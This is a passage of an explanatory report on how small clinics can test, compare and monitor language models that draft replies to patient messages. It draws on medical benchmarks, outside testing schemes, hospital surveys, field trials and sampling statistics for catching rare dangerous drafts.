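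HealthBench can also be too hard for the models that small deployers use. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), almost every version of the models with 7 and 14 billion weights scored zero on its 1,000 most difficult conversations. The clinics couldn't use a score of zero to tell whether fine-tuning had made their model worse. The same researchers trained models on 2,000 HealthBench conversations, so an engineer should also check whether a starting model was trained on the test's conversations.

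In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research. Physicians wrote its conversations and took part in the scoring, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). HealthBench Professional is closer to the clinics' work than the original HealthBench. However, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (The Decoder) reports that OpenAI released it alongside its own product for clinicians and announced that its model had beaten human doctors. A clinic choosing between OpenAI's product and another should want a test from an organisation that sells neither.

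### MedHELM and Medmarks

MedHELM covers more kinds of work than HealthBench. Its developers listed 121 medical tasks, which 29 clinicians checked, and matched benchmarks to the tasks. The 2025 preprint by Bedi, Cui and colleagues, *MedHELM*, had 35 benchmarks. The version published in January 2026 has 37, of which 16 are public, seven require permission and 14 are private.

Three judge models score free-text answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. To check the judges, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The sample is too small to support Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the judges agree with clinicians better than clinicians agree with each other, because the 95% interval for the judges runs from 0.10 to 0.69. For consultation notes, the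 judges' agreement was 0.31, below the clinicians' 0.46.

A full run cost between $805 and $1,850 per model at May 2025 prices, assuming answers of the maximum length. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, generating the answers cost $172 and judging them cost $767. Running the model on the clinics' own graphics card would therefore save only the $172.

An engineer can run a small part of the suite for much less. MedHELM's September 2026 software works with local models, and its basic installation includes four question sets. By default, the judges run on outside companies' services, and their scores may be blank if the engineer has no accounts there. If the clinics add their own patients' messages to the test, this default could send those messages to the outside companies.

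To use the private benchmarks, a developer submits a model to the MedHELM team, which runs it in a secure environment. The clinics should hesitate to submit their models, because a LoRA add-on trained on patient messages can memorise some of those messages.

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) offer *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 open benchmarks. Testing Llama 3.1 8B on the 19 that need no judge model took 19 hours on one data-centre graphics card, which would cost about $38 at their assumed price of $2 an hour. They also found that small and medically fine-tuned models were more likely to ignore instructions about answer format, so simple scoring software marked some correct answers wrong. Their software accepts more formats, but the clinics' engineer should still read some of the answers marked wrong.

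None of these suites is much help in measuring how fine-tuning has changed a local system's safety. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that theirs includes little testing of safety or bias. On those benchmarks, Google's small MedGemma model beat the general model it was built from, but it was the less safe of the two when Nakao and Takemoto had them control a robot. MedHELM has benchmarks for false statements, medical errors and bias. But in MedDialog, the example MedHELM's developers give for patient messaging, the model receives a conversation that already includes the doctor's reply, so it doesn't have to draft one.

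The clinics could use the public suites to choose a starting model, then run a few of the same tests after fine-tuning to check whether the model has lost knowledge. The shop integrator could use NIST's face recognition tests in a similar way.

### Paying someone else to test

#### Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, began matching organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. Its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the results for 17 deployers and 16 testers from nine countries and territories. The products had to be in use or intended for use. Testers had to come from outside the deploying organisation and examine the whole application, including the data sources and software around the model.

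Healthcare was one of ten industries in the pilot. The executive summary presents lessons but no failure rates, so it doesn't show how safe the healthcare applications were. Its most useful lesson for the clinics is that testers rarely relied on ready-made benchmarks, except to look for offensive or harmful content in products for the public. Nobody already had the right test data, so people and AI models had to create realistic and unusual cases. Testers also checked intermediate steps, which in the clinics' system could mean checking whether the software found the right leaflet before judging the draft based on it.

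Most participants used human reviewers, judge models or both, and they needed human experts at every stage. The clinics would therefore still need their own clinicians for the work if they used an outside tester. The pilot took "hundreds of hours" in total, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*, though the foundation doesn't give a figure for each of the 17 applications.

A permanent scheme, which also matches deployers with testers, followed on 7 July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists it as still running in May 2026. Despite its name, it is meant to develop testing standards and a market for testing services, unlike the Airlock. The foundation also drafted a free starter kit. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit covers false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and deliberate attacks. A clinic outside Singapore could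 use it as a checklist, but would have to add medical errors such as missed emergencies.

#### TEF-Health in the EU

TEF-Health is a network of more than 50 hospitals, laboratories and other organisations that sell testing services to makers of health AI. The EU and national governments began funding it in 2023 for five years, and small firms can get discounts. TEF-Health's *Belgian Node Brochure* (2026) gives these prices:

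| Service and provider | Full price | Discounted price |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation, VITO | €175 an hour | €0–100 an hour |
| AI model performance evaluation, Multitel | €1,000–1,300 a day | €700–1,000 a day |
| Clinical validation, HUmani | €63–265 an hour | €48–202 an hour |
| Biostatistics, HUmani | €265 an hour | €202 an hour |

Three days of model evaluation and eight hours with a statistician would cost about €3,700 to €4,600 with the discount, or €5,100 to €6,000 without it. The statistician's time is probably the better purchase for a clinic that already has clinicians to read drafts, because it could prevent a badly designed test from wasting their time.

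Not every small firm gets the discount. TEF-Health scores applicants on six criteria, including their financial record, and the number of discounts depends on the providers' capacity. A Portuguese call offered discounts only to firms with a Portuguese tax number. TEF-Health's *Call #2* covered 270 discounted services and has closed. The network focuses on products that have reached at least the working prototype stage, although EBRAINS's *Service Provider’s Pitches #1* says that CETIC, a Belgian provider, helps with earlier ones.

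These calls and price lists show what firms can buy, but not how many have used the services or whether testing made their products safer. An interested clinic should ask a provider for an example of a language model the provider has tested and the resulting report.

### Sending the test to the data

Hospitals are often unwilling or legally unable to give patient records to an outside tester. MedPerf, a free software platform, lets them keep the records and run the test themselves. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) describes its main components, from which a test would proceed roughly as follows:

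1. The benchmark's organisers package three pieces of software in containers, which run the same way on different computers. One prepares the data, one holds a reference model, and one calculates the scores.
2. An administrator approves the benchmark.
3. Each hospital converts its own records to the common format.
4. The hospital runs the model on these records and scores the output on its own machines.
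5. The hospital shares the scores with the organisers and keeps the records.

The best-known demonstration was a 2022 competition to outline brain tumours on scans, in which MedPerf ran about 40 models at about 30 hospitals on several continents. It showed that the logistics can work at many sites. An outline is simpler to score than a reply to a patient, though, because software can count how many points in the scan the model got right. To score the clinics' draft replies, every site would need the same judge model or clinicians who apply the same standard.

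Preparing the data can also be difficult. MedPerf has no complete system for translating between hospitals' records, so the organisers have to write a converter for each benchmark. If one clinic records allergies in a separate field and another in the notes, a poor converter could make a good model look dangerous.

If five similar clinic groups each tested the same model on 300 messages and found no dangerous drafts, the rule of three would put the average rate of dangerous drafts below 3/1,500, or 0.2%. A group working alone would have to read 1,500 drafts to get the same limit. But the limit applies to the average across all five, so a group with unusual patients could rely only on its own 300 messages, which would put its rate below 1%. The groups would also have to trust each other with a model that may have memorised patients' messages.

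### The abandoned plan for American testing laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, planned a national network of about 30 "assurance labs" to test AI products before hospitals bought them. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* traces the plan from a proposal in late 2023 to its collapse in early 2025. In October 2024 members were still asking who would pay and how poorer organisations would get the results.

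Brian Anderson, the coalition's chief executive, now calls the plan a mistake. He says clinicians turned out to care more about monitoring AI they had already bought. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models. CHAI has since promoted companies that sell monitoring tools.

One of the coalition's projects did come close to the original idea. In May 2025 it announced a partnership with BeeKeeperAI, which tests vendors' heart failure algorithms on data from two medical schools inside a secure system. Accounts differ on whether this counts as a lab. Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* credits CHAI with two established labs, while Fierce Healthcare describes the partnership as only similar to one.

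Critics feared that large companies and hospitals would control which products reached the market. In 2024 Republican lawmakers complained that small businesses had no place in CHAI's governance, and the investment firm a16z objected to the influence of Google, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, later called the coalition a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join. CHAI replied that its work was voluntary and didn't replace regulation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Anderson also denies that CHAI is a gatekeeper, citing its work with community health centres.

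Calling the labs voluntary only partly answers the critics. If most hospitals had refused to buy untested products, startups would in practice have needed a lab's approval. But the network never operated, so nobody knows whether it would have kept startups out. Small clinics might have gained the most, because they can't afford their own testing departments.

CHAI's other main project was guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published on 17 September 2025. It recommends testing AI locally and monitoring it, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance in partnership with Coalition for Health AI* (2025). *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by the lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, points out that the guidance isn't binding. CHAI had promised a playbook by the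 end of 2025, but by early 2026 it had released only a framework for future playbooks. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) notes that it remains unclear in the US who should validate models and who should pay when things go wrong. For now, a clinic that follows the guidance has to do or buy its own local tests.

### When a shared result carries over

Critics of relying on shared results usually argue that the results apply only if the patients, workflow and model version all match those in the original test. Differences between patients can matter a great deal even if the model behaves the same everywhere. In this invented example, two models have drafted replies to a shared set of messages.

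| Type of message | Dangerous drafts, model A | Dangerous drafts, model B | Share of shared test | Share of clinics' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments and bills | 0.5% | 1% | 60% | 20% |
| Medicines | 2% | 3% | 30% | 40% |
| New symptoms | 8% | 4% | 10% | 40% |

The average rate is the sum of each type's share multiplied by its rate:

- Model A, shared test: 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%
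- Model A, clinics: 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 8% = 4.1%
- Model B, shared test: 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.9%
- Model B, clinics: 0.2 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% + 0.4 × 4% = 3.0%

Based on the published average, the clinics would expect model A to produce about two dangerous drafts for their 120 messages a day, but they would get about five. They would also have chosen the wrong model, because B is safer on their messages even though A is safer on the shared test.

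The example also shows that the argument is too strong about patients, because the clinics don't need the same mix of messages if the testers publish a rate for each type. The engineer can then count the clinics' own messages of each type and recalculate the average. This works only if the messages within each type are about equally difficult in the shared test and in the clinics. The recalculated average can also be imprecise. If the shared test had 1,000 messages, only 100 were about new symptoms, and eight dangerous drafts among 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 3.5% to 15%. The estimate for model A in the clinics would then range from about 2.3% to 7%, even if the other two rates were exactly right.

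Recalculating the average can't correct for a different workflow. If clinicians catch four in five dangerous drafts, the 4.1% falls to about 0.8% of the replies patients receive, but if they are tired and catch only half, it falls to about 2%. A benchmark that scores the model alone doesn't measure how many dangerous drafts clinicians catch.

The model version is the hardest condition for a small deployer to meet, because fine-tuning creates a version that nobody else has tested. For example, the starting model's published score would have been a poor guide to Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model. Compressing a model to fit a smaller graphics card can also change it. In tests of one model family, Warner and colleagues found almost no loss of medical accuracy with 8-bit weights but a small, consistent loss with 4-bit weights.

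It is safer for clinics to share test materials than scores. A neighbouring practice could test its own model using the same prompts about blood thinners, the same software and the clinicians' definition of a dangerous draft. If the practices also agree on the types of message and record results separately for each type, they can pool the results for any model they both use.

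## Surveys, field trials and monitoring after launch

Hospitals have more staff and money for testing than small clinics do, so their habits suggest how much testing to expect from clinics. The American Hospital Association regularly surveys hospitals about their information technology. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers about predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy on local data, 74% had checked some for bias, and 79% had monitored some after launch.

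Fewer hospitals had covered all or most of their models: 71% had checked them for accuracy, 57% had checked them for bias and 58% had monitored them. In 2023 the rates were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, and the survey didn't ask about monitoring. Nong and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 survey, summarised by the University of Minnesota, found that 61% of hospitals checked for accuracy and 44% for bias.

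### Which hospitals test their own models

The table shows the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their predictive models in 2024.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 100 beds) | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
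| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Belonging to a larger organisation seems to matter much more than a hospital's size. Small hospitals were 9 percentage points behind large ones on accuracy checks, while independent hospitals were 35 points behind members of a hospital system. This second gap widened from 2023 to 2024, as the rate of accuracy checks fell from 44% to 41% at independent hospitals and rose from 66% to 76% at system members. Fewer than 200 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, so the 3-point fall could easily be due to chance.

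The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. It covers tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a rural hospital could count a test that its parent organisation ran on city patients. The survey also doesn't define a check, so a hospital that compared thousands of predictions with what happened to the patients and one that only looked at a vendor's chart could both report having done one. 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked them for bias.

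*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that about a third of hospitals with predictive models did none of the three kinds of check for most of their models. Of that third, 28% were already using generative AI in their patient record systems.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, which they describe as more than double the 2024 rate. But the 2024 figure of 32% counted only tools built into the record system. By that measure the 2025 figure is 61%, so use roughly doubled. About 42% of hospitals used AI to write patient portal messages, the same use the clinics make of it. The 2025 results cover who uses AI and where it comes from, but not whether anyone tests it locally.

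None of these surveys includes clinics. The clinic group with one engineer resembles an independent hospital more than a member of a large system. Among independent hospitals, 41% check accuracy, and it would be optimistic to assume a higher share of such clinic groups do. Small organisations also have less data to test on. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of rural health care, found that limited data makes evaluations of predictive models less robust.

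Outside pressure to test is still weak. In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a certification for responsible use of AI that covers monitoring, according to HIT Consultant (2026), but the certification is voluntary.

### McLeod Health's comparison of note-writing tools

McLeod Health runs seven hospitals in North and South Carolina. It is far larger than the clinics but has no dedicated research department. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026) describes how McLeod chose a tool that listens to consultations and writes the notes.

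McLeod narrowed the market to four vendors. Its staff wrote 15 scripts for consultations in family medicine, cardiology and general surgery, with complications such as interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. Hospital staff played the patients and three physicians conducted the visits. The vendors had to submit their notes immediately, without editing them. McLeod dropped one vendor over its price and contract terms, which left 45 notes to compare. Twenty-five evaluators ranked the vendors without knowing which vendor had produced each note. Vendor 1 received 57 points, vendor 2 received 44 and vendor 3 received 25.

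McLeod bought vendor 2's product, although another vendor had produced the best notes. The two leading vendors demonstrated how their tools worked with McLeod's record system, and about 90% of the nearly 20 physicians who saw both demonstrations preferred vendor 2. It offered extra functions that may well be worth having, such as summaries of patients' charts and help with billing codes. McLeod had planned to try both products side by side but cancelled the trial because the physicians and technical staff agreed.

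In a 90-day pilot, 49 clinicians started using the tool and 39 kept using it. Frost analysed the 23 who used it enough to meet the study's criteria. Their median time on notes fell from 2.8 to 2.0 minutes per appointment. The pilot had no control group, and McLeod had recruited clinicians already among the quickest at paperwork, so a typical clinician might save more or less. Visits by established patients also rose 8.5%, although McLeod's leaders had asked clinicians to use the time saved to reduce evening work.

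The pilot provides almost no evidence about safety. McLeod did no audits beyond its standard processes, and the first-stage evaluators ranked notes without counting dangerous errors. Even if they had found no errors in a vendor's 15 notes, the true rate could have been as high as 18%. Since then, 250 clinicians have produced nearly 150,000 notes with the tool. If one in 1,000 contained a dangerous error, that would be about 150 notes.

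McLeod received no outside funding for the study, and the vendor charged no usage fees during the pilot. The vendor supplied some of the data, which a McLeod employee checked against the original records. The vendor invited Frost to join its advisory board after he submitted the paper. Frost doesn't give the cost of staff time. If each of the 25 evaluators spent six hours, the total would be 150 hours, about five times what the clinics' main test plan requires.

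The clinics could copy the scripts and the blind comparison much more cheaply, because testing a drafting tool requires only written messages, not actors. They should ask the evaluators to mark dangerous errors as well as choose a favourite.

### Penda Health's studies in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record during a visit, but the clinician makes every decision. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red alert makes the clinician read a warning before continuing.

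#### The 2025 study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

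OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians. The physicians judged only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller records, so some of the apparent reduction in errors may come from better documentation.

Penda found problems in live use that earlier testing had missed. The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and Penda had to rewrite part of the software. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts resolved them only slightly more often than clinicians for whom the tool ran in shadow mode, with its alerts hidden. The difference grew after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues.

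#### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better when clinicians had the same tool. Their randomised trial ran from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't.

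After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show that the tool helped patients recover. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic contributing 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. As in the earlier study, experts gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who had the tool. Better records may lead to better health, but a benefit is hard to detect when about 98% of patients have no treatment failure anyway.

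The trial also shows how little a small safety audit can establish. Before the 2025 study, Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that had enough information to assess. The true rate could still have been about 3%. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, including 11 in the worst category. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because red alerts involve more serious cases and the tool had changed. Still, if 1.1% of the earlier version's outputs had been as bad as those 11, an audit of 99 cases would have had about a one-in-three chance of including none of them.

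The researchers found no link between the tool and any of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths during the trial. But they estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. A clinic group that answers 120 messages a day couldn't run a trial of that size.

Running the model cost $0.04 per patient. That excludes the research assistants who enrolled patients, the follow-up and the expert reviews, which a small deployer would find much harder to pay for. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

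Penda gave a general model written instructions instead of fine-tuning it, so Penda's results can't replace a test of the clinics' model. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, is closer to the clinics in this respect because it fine-tuned a model to answer mothers' questions.

### A monitoring procedure

Monitoring lets a small deployer keep collecting evidence after launch, when real messages arrive every day. It also helps to detect drift, a change in behaviour or accuracy since the system was tested. Drift can occur even if the model stays the same, for example when patients start asking about a new medicine. The clinics could follow these steps:

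1. **Freeze and log the version.** The engineer gives a version number to each combination of weights, LoRA add-on, prompt, settings and reference documents. The software saves every message, draft and final reply under that number, on the clinics' own machines.
2. **Rerun a fixed test set after every change.** The old and new versions answer the same prompts, so that a paired test can compare them. A new prompt or leaflet counts as a change.
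3. **Run the new version in shadow mode.** For a week or two, it drafts replies to real messages that nobody sends, while clinicians keep using the old version.
4. **Review a random sample and all flagged cases.** A clinician who didn't handle the message reads it with the draft and the reply. Flags can come from a guardrail model, a colleague or a patient's complaint.
5. **Record edits and overrides.** Clinicians choose a reason when they make a major change, such as "incomplete", "wrong" or "could have hurt someone".
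6. **Set a threshold for switching off.** The clinics decide before launch which results will stop the system, and who can stop it without asking permission.
7. **Report incidents.** Staff know whom to tell about a dangerous draft, even if someone caught it in time. The engineer adds the case to the test set, and the clinics tell the supplier or regulator where the rules require it.

*“AI-Enabled” Without the Hype* (Trujillo and Ochoa-Ruiz, 2026) recommends several of the same measures to rural and community clinics, including incident reports and a way to pause or roll back a tool. It also suggests listing every AI tool in use, because AI often arrives unnoticed inside scheduling or record software. A clinic would not apply any part of the procedure to a tool it hadn't listed.

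The fixed test set occasionally needs new cases, which the clinicians can supply. PATH's *Designing Trust* describes how 145 Kenyan nurses collected 5,338 medical scenarios from their own work, about 37 each. At that rate, the clinics' twelve clinicians would collect about 440. Writing and checking good answers takes longer. In Kenya, 51 clinicians answered the nurses' questions, and expert panels evaluated models' responses to only 500 of those questions.

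A shadow period can show whether a new version writes dangerous drafts, but not how clinicians will react to them. Penda learned that its clinicians were ignoring red alerts only after the alerts became visible to them. The clinics should therefore also watch a new version closely during its first few weeks of live use.

To freeze the version, the shop integrator may have to turn off automatic adaptation, or at least save a copy of the model at regular intervals. Guards can record whether each alert was correct, and the integrator can keep applying the limits on false alarms from its shadow period. Missed thefts are harder to monitor because they leave no alert to review, so the integrator should stage a few new thefts every few months as well as replay its old recordings.

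### How long a rare failure can stay hidden

Suppose one draft in 200 is dangerous and a clinician reviews 20 randomly chosen drafts a week. The chance that at least one of the 20 is dangerous is:

1 − (199/200)²⁰ = 9.5%

By the rule of three, the clinics need about 600 reviews, which would take 30 weeks, to have a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous draft. If the clinics handle 600 messages a week, the model would write about 90 dangerous drafts in that time. If clinicians caught four in five, 18 would reach patients, and more would if clinicians came to trust the tool and read less carefully.

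These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every dangerous draft. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of them, it would take 37 weeks. The clinics may also change the model before then. If they retrain it every 13 weeks, they will review 260 drafts from each version and have a 27% chance of never seeing this failure in a given version.

Reviewing risky cases first can shorten the wait considerably. Suppose a simple rule marks a fifth of messages as high-risk because they mention new symptoms, pregnancy or certain medicines. If this group contains 80% of the dangerous drafts, 2% of high-risk drafts are dangerous, compared with 0.125% of routine ones. The last column of the table shows what happens if the rule puts every dangerous draft in the routine group.

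| Weekly reviews | Chance of seeing a dangerous draft in one week | Weeks for a 95% chance | Weeks if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 9.5% | 30 | 30 |
| 15 high-risk, 5 routine | 27% | 10 | 96 |
| 20 high-risk | 33% | 8 | Never |

The mixed sample is probably the best choice. It is almost as fast as reviewing only high-risk drafts, and it gives the clinics some chance of finding out if their idea of risk is wrong.

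A sample chosen this way makes the overall failure rate look too high unless the engineer corrects for it. Suppose that after ten weeks the reviewer has found three dangerous drafts among 150 high-risk ones and none among 50 routine ones. The raw rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. The rate among high-risk drafts is 3/150, or 2%, but only a fifth of all messages are high-risk, so the estimated overall rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0% = 0.4%. This estimate is uncertain, because finding no dangerous drafts among 50 routine ones rules out only rates above about 6% in that group.

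The clinics can also do more reviews at the start, as Utah's prescribing pilot does. At 100 random drafts a week, they would reach 600 in six weeks, which would take a clinician 20 hours at two minutes a draft. Reviewing 20 a week for a year would take about 35 hours and cost between $1,700 and $5,200 at the hourly rates used for the main test plan.

### What edits and overrides can reveal

Major edits are much more common than dangerous drafts, so they can reveal a change in the model sooner. Suppose clinicians normally make major edits to 5% of drafts. In a week with 600 messages, they would make major edits to about 30, and the count would exceed 46 by chance in only about one week in 500. If the rate doubled to 10%, the count would exceed 46 in about 97% of weeks. The clinics could therefore investigate whenever the count exceeds 46 and would usually notice a doubling within a week.

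The number of rewritten drafts might rise for reasons other than the model, such as a flu outbreak that brings in harder messages or a new clinician who rewrites more drafts. An unusually low count also needs checking, because clinicians may have stopped reading the drafts carefully.

An override doesn't prove that the model was wrong. In the Penda trial, clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 red-alert cases that experts reviewed. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 716 of the 1,000. The clinics should have a second clinician read a sample of overrides before the engineer trains the model to imitate them.

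Penda's managers also tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. The clinics could similarly track how often clinicians send a draft unchanged after a guardrail model flags it. A high rate could mean that the guardrail flags too many drafts or that clinicians ignore its flags, and reading 20 of those replies would probably show which.

A single serious failure can be reason enough to switch the system off, so the clinics shouldn't base that decision on a count of ordinary edits. They might stop using the system to draft replies about medicines as soon as a dangerous reply reaches a patient, and switch it off entirely if this happens twice in a month. They would resume only after they find the cause and the system passes the fixed test set again. Stopping causes little disruption, since clinicians can still write replies themselves.

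### The Canadian toolkit

Few small clinics will follow such a procedure without simpler guidance. Digital Health Canada, a professional association, publishes a Clinical AI Toolkit for organisations that lack analysts or time for a long study. In its "minimum viable evaluation", an organisation chooses one use of AI, tracks two to four indicators for a short time, and decides whether to continue, refine, expand or stop.

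Digital Health Canada's *What Evaluating Clinical AI Looks Like in Practice* (2026) applies this to a note-writing tool in primary care. The example uses five indicators: time per task, hours saved, value to clinicians, user satisfaction, and observed harm or safety concerns. The tool seemed to save time, users mostly liked it, and nobody observed any harm, but the quality of the notes varied. The organisation kept the tool and improved its guidance to clinicians before using the tool more widely.

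Digital Health Canada's *Making Decisions with Early AI Signals in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that an organisation consider expanding use of a tool if the indicators are consistently positive and there are no meaningful safety concerns. The organisation should refine the tool if results are mixed, reassess if they are unclear, and stop or pause if they are negative or raise safety concerns. The guidance explicitly doesn't require statistical significance for these decisions.

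The toolkit's approach is a sensible way to find out whether a tool is useful. If clinicians save several minutes on most notes, a few weeks of use will show it. McLeod judged its pilot in a similar way, weighing benefits against costs without fixed numerical targets. The approach would also stop a tool that causes frequent, obvious harm.

The pilot is unlikely to detect rare harm, though. If it covers 200 notes and one note in 1,000 is dangerous, there is an 82% chance that it will include no dangerous notes. If one in 200 is dangerous, the chance is still 37%. If clinicians also notice only half of the dangerous notes, the chance that nobody observes any harm rises to 61%. If nobody observes harm and the results on the other four indicators are good, the organisation would meet the toolkit's conditions for expanding.

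The toolkit's safety indicator records only whether anyone observed harm. It would be more useful if the clinic wrote "no dangerous notes in 200 checked, so the rate is probably below 1.5%". The clinic could then decide whether that limit is low enough before giving the tool to more clinicians. As use grows, it could keep checking notes and lower the limit if it finds no dangerous ones.
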